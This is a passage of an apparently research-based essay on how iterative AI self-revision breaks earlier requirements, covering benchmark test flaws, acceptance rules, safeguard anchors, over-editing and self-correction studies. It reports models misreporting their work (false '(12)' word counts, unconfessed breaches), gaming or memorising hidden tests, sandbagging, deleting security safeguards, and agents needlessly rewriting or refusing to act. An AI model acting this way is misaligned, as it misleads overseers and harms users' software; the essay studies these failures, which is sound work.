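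In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One description reported only that a mathematical function missed one root, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three separate problems. According to a later analysis by OpenAI, the tests were this strict because developers had written them to confirm one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

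The 59.4% applies to problems that o3 found hard, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 have no faults. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave a lower estimate, with 5% to 10% of problems flawed. METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one. METR's result is compatible with the 59.4% because a faulty test may reject only some correct solutions, and METR did not pick its issues for difficulty.

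Testing the first draft reduces the harm from a bad check. If a test checks for something the task does not require, the draft will probably fail it too, and the requirement counts as never met. This inflates the overall failure rate but not the count of violating revisions. Testing the draft does not help when the draft happens to pass the bad test. Suppose a first draft for the pylint task contained a function called `get_annotation`, and a later round renamed it. The held-out test would record a new break even though the program still worked. Someone should therefore read at least a sample of the newly broken cases before reporting the rate.

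Models are not yet reliable at writing or auditing such checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of model-written tests for repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution. In *Accepted but Wrong*, a model auditing the hidden requirements judged 11 of 40 sampled sets too strict. Three human reviewers, one of them a co-author of the paper, upheld none of these objections, though two of the reviewers considered a different set too strict.

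A strict check should at least accept several correct solutions with different designs. If it accepts only the reference solution, it measures similarity to that solution and not whether the task was done.

### Hidden checks that become targets

Keeping tests out of the loop does not help if the model learned them in training. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public projects, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one Django task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included statements that this parameter had appeared around Django 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

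If a model remembers the official tests, the measured rate of violating revisions could be too low, because the model will avoid breaking what the tests cover but may still break requirements they don't cover. Using private tasks, or tests written after the model was trained, avoids this problem.

A hidden check also becomes part of the grade when someone uses it to choose among results. Suppose a loop keeps producing broken results, and each has a 10% chance of passing the hidden check. If the operator restarts the loop whenever a result fails the check, the chance that a broken result passes within ten runs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

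Feedback makes it easier for wrong revisions to pass the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an attacker tried to find wrong patches that would pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. An evaluator who tells the developers which held-out test failed gives them similar feedback, even if they only use it to rewrite the prompt.

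A held-out set therefore becomes less reliable with use. The evaluator can slow this by reporting only overall counts and recording each time someone consults the set. Once a failure has led to a change in the loop, the test that found it belongs with the visible tests, where it can prevent the same fault from returning. The evaluator then needs a held-out replacement, and must also run it on the first drafts before comparing the new results with the old.

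## Keeping a revision from undoing what was right

A test that has caught a broken requirement can stop later revisions from breaking that requirement again, but only if the loop rejects any revision that fails the test. If passing the test only adds a point to the grade, a revision can break the requirement and still score higher by gaining points elsewhere.

### The acceptance rule

Write *g* for the grade, *x* for the current version and *x′* for the revision. Someone lists the requirements to protect, with a check for each. Let *h*(*i*, *x*) be 1 if version *x* passes check *i*, and 0 if it fails. The rule is:

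```
accept x' if   g(x') > g(x)
         and   h(i, x') = 1  for every i with h(i, x) = 1
otherwise keep x
```

If every check is accurate, then the grade never falls and each accepted version meets every listed requirement that an earlier accepted version met. The final version therefore meets every listed requirement that the first draft met, however long the loop runs.

Suppose the list for the bank function includes a test that it refuses overdrafts. The loop then rejects the revision that deletes the check and keeps the round 1 version, which scores two out of three. On another try, it can satisfy the rule by changing `>=` to `>`. The function still accepts negative amounts, because the draft never refused them and the rule protects only what already works. Without the overdraft test on the list, the loop accepts the deletion as before.

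Imperfect checks give weaker protection. In the earlier erosion example, a requirement with a 3% chance of breaking in each round had a 74% chance of surviving ten rounds. If a check catches four out of five breaks and the loop retries after each rejection, the chance of surviving ten accepted revisions rises to 94%. It would be lower if the reviser tailored its work to the check.

Keeping the old version also protects later work. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of failing tests, and that a new request failed about twice as often on broken code as on clean code.

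### Protecting safeguards in code

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, applied a similar rule to security. They first measured how much damage revisions did without the rule. They started with 24 short Python and Java programs that had working safeguards and tests. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, producing 96 chains of revisions. In 43.7% of chains, the scanner Semgrep found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. The rate was 52.8% when the requests were for new features, and 28.6% even when they were for better security.

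The GPT-4o count is for the August 2024 version and includes vulnerabilities of every severity. For three other models, Chen and colleagues counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, and found that 10.5% of chains got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The different criteria make it impossible to tell whether these models did better than GPT-4o.

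An obvious remedy is to run the scanner after every round and reject any revision that adds a vulnerability. Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-Nano, and by the scanner's count no chain got worse. They also had Claude Opus 4.5, which played no part in accepting revisions, look for security faults that the scanner misses. It found more of these faults at the end than at the start in 20.8% of chains, compared with 12.5% without the scanner check.

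A scanner looks for dangerous code, so it can miss the removal of a safeguard. In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated user input. The database queries were still written in a safe form, so the scanner reported nothing.

This explains why hidden degradation continued, but not why it rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. However, their chains changed about as many lines with the scanner (71,348) as without it (71,998). The two percentages correspond to 20 and 12 of 96 chains, a difference that could be due to chance. Rejecting revisions that failed the tests gave a rate of 22.9%, while using both the tests and the scanner gave 12.5%, the same as no protection. The data show that the scanner did not reduce hidden degradation, but they are weak evidence that it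 caused an increase.

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS therefore protects the safeguards. Before each round, it searches the code for them and turns them into constraints called anchors. It looks for functions with names such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`. It also traces data backwards from risky operations, such as opening a file, to find functions that check user input along the way, whatever their names. It uses a library of patterns to find other defences, such as code that raises an error when a user lacks permission. It also adds general rules for each type of program, for example that a program handling files must normalise every path.

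The model then writes a revision, which has to pass four checks:

1. All the program's tests pass.
2. The scanner finds no more vulnerabilities than before.
3. The numbers of added and deleted lines stay within a limit.
4. The important anchors are intact.

After most failures, the system tells the model what went wrong and lets it try again. If a critical anchor is missing or the attempts run out, the system keeps the previous version. These checks correspond to the second half of the acceptance rule, since they don't require any grade to rise. The scanner check is looser than the rule because it compares totals, so a revision could replace one vulnerability with another and still pass.

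With the full system, hidden degradation fell from 12 chains to 2 in 96 (2.1%), a drop that chance is unlikely to explain. But Opus looked for faults such as missing defences and weak error handling, and the anchors protect against much the same faults, so the result is little evidence about damage elsewhere. The researchers confirmed only three example cases by hand. They tested parts of the system separately but did not report hidden degradation for those tests, so the anchors' own contribution is unknown. All the programs were single files of at most 392 lines.

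### Giving the reviser the original task

Checks catch bad revisions after the model has written them, but telling the model what to preserve might prevent some of them. Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *AEGIX PULSE*, tested a version of this on 48 social media posts. In both conditions, DeepSeek-V3 received a post and a request for a small change. In one condition, it also received the original task, a brand profile and style notes. The company's production system also records what must stay unchanged and what may change, but the experiment did not test that list separately.

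A judge model scored each revision from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Four measured preservation, such as whether the revision kept the facts and the untouched content, and the fifth measured whether it carried out the request. The lowest of the five scores was used as the "preservation" score. Its average rose from 4.46 to 4.75 with the extra context, an increase that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

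Even if the gain is real, it probably has little to do with preservation. Fact preservation was perfect in both conditions. The average score for carrying out the request rose from 4.50 to 4.79, the same amount as the overall average. These averages are so close to the overall ones that the request score must have determined nearly every overall score. Human reviewers also saw a small gain on half of the tasks, but they often disagreed with each other.

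SWE-Gate and DriftBench showed that models can break a constraint even when they have it in writing, so it is safer to give the reviser the list and also enforce it through the acceptance rule.

### Asking and training for smaller edits

No list of what to protect covers everything, so it also helps if the reviser changes less. Code that a revision leaves alone usually keeps working, even if it isn't on the list.

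Models often change far more than a repair needs. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions, so that they knew the smallest repair. They measured over-editing as:

```
excess = d(model's repair, buggy code) - d(smallest repair, buggy code)
```

Here *d* is the number of tokens that differ, divided by the length of the longer version. In one case, changing one line was enough, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines. Both repairs passed the same five tests.

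Zhu and colleagues also examined 530 heavily over-edited repairs that passed the tests. GPT-5.5 labeled 34.7% of them as changing the function's output, its side effects or the way it modified data. Such changes could break other code that relies on the function.

Asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. This instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it does not solve the problem. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports that leading models such as GPT-5.1-Codex passed more than 76% of its tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when they were told to make minimal changes. Repeated rounds of debugging did not help much.

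Tools that allow small edits may not help either. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read files, write files and run code, their documents lost about 6 percentage points more content on average than without them. The models tended to write files rather than make changes with code. The tools were basic, and a better system might lose less.

Training can make the habit of making small repairs more durable, depending on the method. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of minimal repairs, it fixed 93% of bugs of the kinds it had seen but only 46% of other kinds, and its general coding ability fell. Reinforcement learning with a reward for small, correct repairs worked better. The model fixed 78% of unfamiliar bugs, with little excess editing and no loss of general coding ability.

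Rewarding a model only for correctness can make over-editing worse. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way in *QiMeng-PRepair*. On Python bugs, the share of attempts that were correct and no larger than the reference repair fell from 61% to 47%. They then added a penalty for larger edits that applied only when enough of the model's attempts at a problem were correct. This raised the share to 82%. About 90% of attempts were correct with either reward.

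A small edit can still do damage. Deleting the bank's overdraft check, for example, removes only two lines. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) rewarded edits that were needed for the repair, not just small ones. To test an edit, they put it into the reference solution in place of the corresponding correct fix and ran the tests. The reward combined the share of bugs fixed, the share of changed lines that were necessary, and the ordinary test result.

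They also asked the models to fix programs that were already correct, which measures directly how often a reviser breaks working code:

| Model | Training reward | Buggy programs fixed | Lines changed per bug task | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None (untrained) | 36.5% | 15.3 | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Tests and edit size | 53.3% | 3.7 | 18.8% |
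| Qwen3.5-4B | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None (untrained) | 72.9% | 7.4 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Tests only | 76.3% | 7.9 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Tests and edit size | 77.3% | 2.7 | **16.6%** |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 2.6 | 11.1% |

When the larger model was penalised for edit size, its edits were about two thirds smaller than when it was trained on tests alone, but it broke more correct programs. Edit size is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the code still works. PreciseCoder broke the smallest share of correct programs in both groups, but that was still more than one in ten. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model without this training, broke 9.3%.

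### What protection costs

The first drawback is blocked improvements. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS rejected 39% of candidate revisions and completed 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% for the unprotected loop. Without explanations of earlier failures, the system completed only 66% of the changes, and the share of rejected candidates that led to a successful retry fell from 53% to 23%.

The loss can be smaller, as in *TDAD* (2026), which describes a system that shows a coding agent which tests its change could affect. With this system, the share of issues resolved fell only from 31% to 29%, although the share of tasks with no patch rose from 14% to 26%. No patch in these experiments both resolved its issue and broke a working test, so rejecting the patches that broke working tests would not have discarded any successful ones.

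Adding checks increases the chance that a sound revision is wrongly rejected. If each of 20 checks wrongly rejects 2% of sound revisions, and the errors are independent, the loop rejects about a third of them. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately told agents that correct work had failed, about 98% of the needless repair rounds left it working. One false alarm for every ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points, but one false alarm for every two correct submissions cancelled most of the benefit of checking.

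The rule can also block a good change that takes several steps, such as one that removes an old component before its replacement works. The loop can avoid this by completing all the steps on a separate copy and applying the rule only to the final result.

Encouraging caution has a similar drawback. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports for problems that someone had already fixed. The agents changed the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first, and to change nothing if it was gone, raised the share of tasks on which it correctly left the code alone from 60.5% to 88.5%. The first instruction alone lowered that share to 47.5%. But when an earlier patch had fixed the bug only partly or incorrectly, both instructions together also raised the share of cases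 in which the agent wrongly did nothing, from 77.3% to 93.6%.

Another drawback is that someone has to keep the list up to date. If the bank decides to allow overdrafts, the old test will block the change until someone removes that test. An outdated requirement that the current version already fails cannot block a revision under the acceptance rule, but it can still mislead a reviser that reads it.

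Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects whose instruction files asked for outdated conventions. When two coding agents added features, 90.1% of their choices followed the file instead of the existing code. One agent, Codex CLI, rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the original tests failed in 17 of those. Adding a sentence that told the agents to follow the code when it disagreed with the documentation stopped the rewrites, and every run then passed its tests. However, the file was outdated in every project, and the same sentence could do harm when the file is right and the code is wrong.

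SCAFFOLD-CEGIS automatically removes some old constraints. Low-priority anchors expire after five rounds and medium-priority ones after ten, unless the code they protect is still there. The most important anchors never expire. The model can also request to move an anchor when it moves a safeguard. If revisions keep violating an anchor and the system eventually accepts one, it may weaken that anchor. This is risky because repeated violations may mean either that the constraint is out of date or that revisions keep breaking a constraint that still matters. AEGIX PULSE handles a change of task more safely by asking the user to confirm any request that would change a post's audience, topic or goal before it starts a new task description.

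Someone also has to write the list. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS can do much of this automatically because safeguards in code often have recognisable names and forms, and a program's existing tests cover some of its other behaviour. Essays and research plans rarely have such markers or tests, so their authors have to name the figures, claims and limits that must be kept. Each item needs a check that runs on every revision, so it makes sense to start with the requirements whose loss would do the most harm.

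## Relying on a model to correct itself as a form of oversight

People cannot write requirements, run checks and read results for everything that models now produce. An obvious way to save their time is to have the model criticize and repair its own draft, so that people check only the final version or the criticism. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argued in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that criticism is a natural thing to ask of a model, because confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. If this also holds for essays and plans, people could supervise work that they could not judge alone.

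Their experiment gave the idea some support. They trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries, then asked people to list the faults in a summary. People found a fault in 54% of the model's summaries without help, and in 78% when they could also see eight of the model's criticisms. Some of the extra faults may have been trivial, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found 27% of these flaws unaided and 45% with the model's criticisms, so they still missed more than half even with help. The share of valid complaints hardly changed.

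Five things have to go right for a model to catch and repair a violating revision. The table shows how each could fail in the bank example, after the tool has deleted the overdraft check.

| The model must | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Know the requirement | Nobody mentioned overdrafts, and the model doesn't infer the rule |
| Notice the breach | It rereads the function and judges it correct |
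| Say so | It detects a problem but leaves it out of its report |
| Fix it | It adds a warning but still lets the withdrawal through |
| Break nothing else | It restores the old check, and customers again cannot empty their accounts |

If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). This is approximate because a rewrite can repair a fault that the model never detected. If a person reads the model's report, the first three steps are enough to alert them to the fault, even when the repair fails.

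### Knowing the requirement and noticing the breach

In early tests, models were poor at spotting their own mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, then answer again. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In one version of the test, the researchers used the answer key to end the loop as soon as an answer was right.

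| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | **38.1%** | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, every score fell. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. The answer key prevented this, though some of the gain on CommonSenseQA probably came from extra guesses at multiple-choice questions.

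Asking a model to review its answer may itself make the answer worse, because the request suggests that something is wrong. Llama 2 scored 62.0% on GSM8K before any review. After one review, it scored between 43.5% and 58.0% across three different wordings of the request.

Huang and colleagues also found that some reported successes came from giving the model instructions at the review stage that could have been in the first prompt. In one task, the model had to write a text containing a list of given words. With the original prompts from *Self-Refine*, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

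Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found the same weakness in other work, including Constitutional AI, where the first prompt did not ask for a harmless answer. Their survey of research up to May 2024 found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks from its own prompted feedback. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and after training on large amounts of feedback. It also worked when the model could split an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York, into parts that were easy to check. They concluded that models could not reliably produce good feedback, although they could use it.

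Later models, which reason at length before answering, still seem to gain little from revising their answers without feedback. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against a checklist of about ten questions written for that problem, and an answer passed only if it satisfied all of them. Over five turns without feedback, the models' pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points.

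Lee and colleagues then gave some models more help:

| Help during revision | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| (First draft) | 4.7% | 29.5% |
| None | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| The items that the last version failed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

They take the jump from the second row to the third as evidence that models can revise but cannot tell what needs fixing. However, the checklist also gives the model the requirements, and an item could even reveal part of the right content, since the researchers and their models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers. The jump therefore mixes the effect of knowing a requirement with that of noticing a failure to meet it. The step from the third row to the fourth is better evidence about noticing, because the model already had the full list and gained another 19 to 22 points when told which items it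 had failed.

When the models received feedback on only half of the checklist, they mostly fixed the items the feedback covered and still did poorly on the rest. This pattern underlies many of the revisions that break the original task.

Unaided revision helps in some cases. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on the law problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved substantially on a set of competition mathematics problems. The pass rate is also strict, so a model that fixed two of three faults in an answer would get no credit.

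*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) applied a more forgiving test by measuring whether a revision resolved the problem a user had raised. On 1,000 examples of natural data, a large model resolved 70% of these problems without seeing the feedback and 89% with it. A small model resolved 26% and 53%. These results suggest that large models find many faults alone, but a user's complaint still adds information they lack.

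### Whether models overrate their own work

A model that wrote a mistake may be badly placed to find it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this as self-bias, the average amount by which a model's score for its own text exceeds the true score:

```
bias = average of ( model's own score - true score )
```

Six models revised translations, texts and mathematical solutions for up to ten rounds, and kept a revision only if they scored it higher than the previous version. The main proxy for translation quality was an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. The models' scores for their own translations rose, but the measured quality did not. One graduate student also rated samples from three models on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). GPT-4's bias, the amount by which its scores exceeded the student's, grew from 8.1 points to 14.6 over ten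 rounds.

In one example, the source text said that some mice used to have diabetes and no longer did, but GPT-4's translation reversed this. After two revisions, the translation began, "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The revisions had replaced "At this point" with "Presently" but kept the reversed meaning. The human score was −11 before and after the revisions, while GPT-4 raised its own score from −11 to 0.

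Part of this growth in bias may come from keeping versions that scored well by luck, as in *AIRA2*, even if the model has no preference for its own writing. The measure also doesn't compare the model's scores for its own text with its scores for someone else's. It shows that models overrate the output of such a loop, but not that they do so because they wrote it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a blind spot in which models fail to correct errors in their own output but do correct the same errors from an outside source.

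*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) looked for a different effect of authorship. The researchers collected 85 drafts that each broke a simple instruction, such as "include a certain word", and found one small edit to repair each draft. A program confirmed that the edit fixed the breach and broke no other checkable instruction. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another company separately accepted or rejected it in a new conversation.

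Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there was no sign that models were more resistant to good edits of their own work. The comparison is rough because the outside models varied greatly in strictness. Guey and Bougault also tested only four mid-tier models, on instructions that leave little room for taste.

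These results are compatible because a model can overlook a fault in its own work and still accept a correction from someone else. For oversight, failure to find the fault may therefore matter more than resistance to correction, and outside criticism can help even when the model makes the repair itself.

Outside criticism should come from a source that makes different mistakes from the model it is checking. When Huang and colleagues had copies of one model debate their answers to GSM8K, accuracy was 83.0% with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent answers from the same model.

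### Saying what it noticed

A model may detect a fault and still not report it. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them once using the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and once using people's judgments of how serious the model's written criticisms were. If the estimates lead to better choices than the criticisms do, the model has useful information that its criticisms leave out.

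The estimates did better than the criticisms on summaries and on a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for larger and smaller models. However, an estimate can be right for reasons that no criticism could express. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognize the style of a labeler whose answers often have faults, without detecting a fault in the particular answer.

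Ordinary training can also discourage a model from reporting its faults, since an answer that admits to breaking an instruction may earn a lower reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for avoiding this problem. After the model answers, a system message asks for a separate report, called a confession. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each, and names any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty and completeness. The confession never changes the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

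OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. In one, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the true counts differed. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is out of all cases, including those where the model obeyed. If it disobeyed in half of all cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of its breaches, but if it disobeyed in a tenth, it failed to confess to 44%. A reader therefore needs to know how often the model disobeyed before concluding that it confessed to nearly everything.

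A model could learn to confess dishonestly if the judge that rewards its confessions is easy to fool. OpenAI tested this by training both answers and confessions against a weak judge. The model learned to trick the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a hypothetical programming task so hard that an honest solution passes 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest one only has to show how the trick worked, which is easy to do and to verify. The honest confession earns more reward on average if the judge confirms it more than half the time.

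Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to call the behavior a failure instead of expressing doubt. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Most of these cases were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit doing so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

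Confessions mainly address a model's failure to report its breaches. According to OpenAI, almost all the breaches that confessions missed occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a confession may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. Many violating revisions are probably unrecognized mistakes, in which the reviser removes something without realizing it was required. In DriftBench, models could restate a constraint correctly and still mark it as met when it wasn't. Neither OpenAI post tests whether confession training would change this.

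A confession also covers only the model's latest answer. The model might report that a function allows overdrafts, but not that an earlier version blocked them. An operator could ask for a confession about each version, or ask the model which requirements the revision stopped meeting.

Asking a model in advance how it will behave is a poor substitute for asking it to confess afterwards, when it can reread what it has written. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions of their own behavior with what they did in nine evaluations and found almost no correlation (*r* = 0.04). Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" with the same items gave 0.28.

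### Acting on a correct complaint

After a model or a person correctly identifies a fault, the model still has to repair it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this step by giving models exact feedback. A program checked each text against fixed rules and reported every remaining violation. For a text of the wrong length, the report gave the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or remove, and any required phrases that were missing. Other tasks required certain words in certain places, or a set number of sentences along with forbidden words or length limits.

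Nineteen models each received 480 tasks of each type and could revise up to eight times. A run succeeded when one version met every constraint. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
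| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

These rates include runs where the first draft was already right, so they don't measure repair alone. To isolate repair, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave different models the same drafts to revise for length. Llama 3.1 8B still beat three other small models by 42 to 77 points. It also did better than the larger Qwen3 32B, so size was a poor guide to performance. Another Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged when the change requested in the report was anywhere from 10 fewer words to 20 more.

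When a constraint is simple and a program can check it, the best models reliably act on correct complaints, so the quality of the complaint now matters more than the model's ability to act on it. A model that follows complaints this reliably may also follow wrong ones, as the reviser in Kumar and colleagues' experiment did when the judge could not see the instruction.

Operators of weaker models need another safeguard. In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model had produced the same text more than once. Runs with early repetition were also less likely to succeed later. Clearing the earlier conversation helped two small models stop repeating themselves, but their success rates rose only to 22% and 8%. A program can easily detect an identical draft, and that is a good time to hand the task to another model or a person.

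Acting on feedback is harder when the task is hard. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at mathematics, science and knowledge questions. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution, and a filter masked the final answer in that feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts, after which the models largely stopped improving. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback.

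The researchers had another model, o4-mini, sort the problems that two Claude 3.7 models failed to solve by cause of failure. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of the failures to "feedback resistance", depending on the test. The only other categories were bad feedback and miscellaneous faults, so this one would include models that understood the feedback but could not solve the problem, as well as models that stubbornly resisted it. Inability probably explains the failures on one artificial arithmetic task, where no model scored above 20%.

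On multiple-choice questions, stubbornness is a better explanation. Models often returned to the same one or two wrong options after learning that those options were wrong. Discarding earlier wrong answers improved the results, but not enough to reach the target. High confidence in the first answer did not predict the problem.

The two studies differ mainly in how much work the feedback leaves for the model. "Remove seven words" almost specifies the repair, but after "your second step is wrong" the model still has to do most of the mathematics. The models in *Feedback Friction* are also more than a year older. In RefineBench, where the feedback named missing content, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 98.4% of the problems after five turns, but GPT-5 passed only 79.0%. GPT-4.1 both chose the feedback and graded the results, so some of these gains may reflect answers that suited that judge.

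### Breaking nothing else

A model that is good at fixing reported faults can still damage the rest of the work. Jiang, Liu and colleagues counted a repair only if the final text met all the listed constraints, but their program would accept a text that reached exactly the right length by losing an important qualification. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.8% in that experiment, yet when Zhan and colleagues asked it to fix programs that were already correct, it broke 9.3% of them.

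Small edits to separate requirements are less risky. In an early trial, Guey and Bougault looked for edits that fixed one checkable instruction while breaking another, and found none. But the author models' objections to the "good" edits show what such a check can miss. In 38 of 39 rejections, the stated reason was a flaw in the edit, not a preference for the original. One objection was that an edit inserted the required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. The program had accepted this edit because it didn't check rhymes.

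If the model's objection was correct, the edit was a violating revision and the model was right to refuse it. A loop that treats the program's grade as final would ignore such objections. Sending them to a person would be safer, since they may identify requirements that the grade omits.

### What a reviewer learns from a polished revision

The proposal's final safeguard is a person who reads the result. That person rarely has time to check everything, so they look for signs of trouble, such as a clumsy passage or a stated doubt. Revision can remove these signs without removing the fault. The translation about mice became smoother while its meaning stayed reversed. Xu and colleagues found more generally that self-revision improved fluency but did not necessarily make the improvement the prompt asked for.

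An invented example shows how this can leave a reviewer worse off, even when revision improves the work. Suppose that 20 of 100 drafts contain a serious fault, and that signs of trouble appear in 12 of the faulty drafts and 16 of the sound ones. A reviewer who has time to read 28 drafts carefully chooses those with signs of trouble and finds every fault in them. A model then revises all 100 drafts. It repairs 5 of the faulty ones, including 3 that had signs of trouble, but removes every sign of trouble from all the drafts.

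| What the reviewer has | Faulty documents | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts only | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Revisions only | 15 | about 4 | about 11 |
| Both versions | 15 | 9 | 6 |

A reviewer who has only the revisions must choose 28 at random, and more faults get through than before, even though fewer documents are faulty. If the reviewer also has the drafts, they can use the signs in them to decide which revisions to read.

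The size of this effect in practice is unknown, because Saunders and colleagues did not show reviewers a draft next to its revision. In their study, people could find no fault with over 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with under 15% of the weakest model's. Some of that difference reflects better summaries, but even among summaries in which people had found a fault, the stronger models' were harder to criticize.

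A revision can also contain misleading reassurance. The "(12)" after a sentence of a different length looks like evidence that someone counted. A closing checklist with every constraint marked as met, or a list of criticisms marked as resolved, can have the same effect. A reviewer may reasonably assume that the model has covered those points and look elsewhere.

Keeping both versions also shows what the revision removed. The final bank function is short and tidy, and nothing in it suggests that it ever refused an overdraft. A comparison with the version before makes the loss obvious:

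```diff
 def withdraw(balance, amount):
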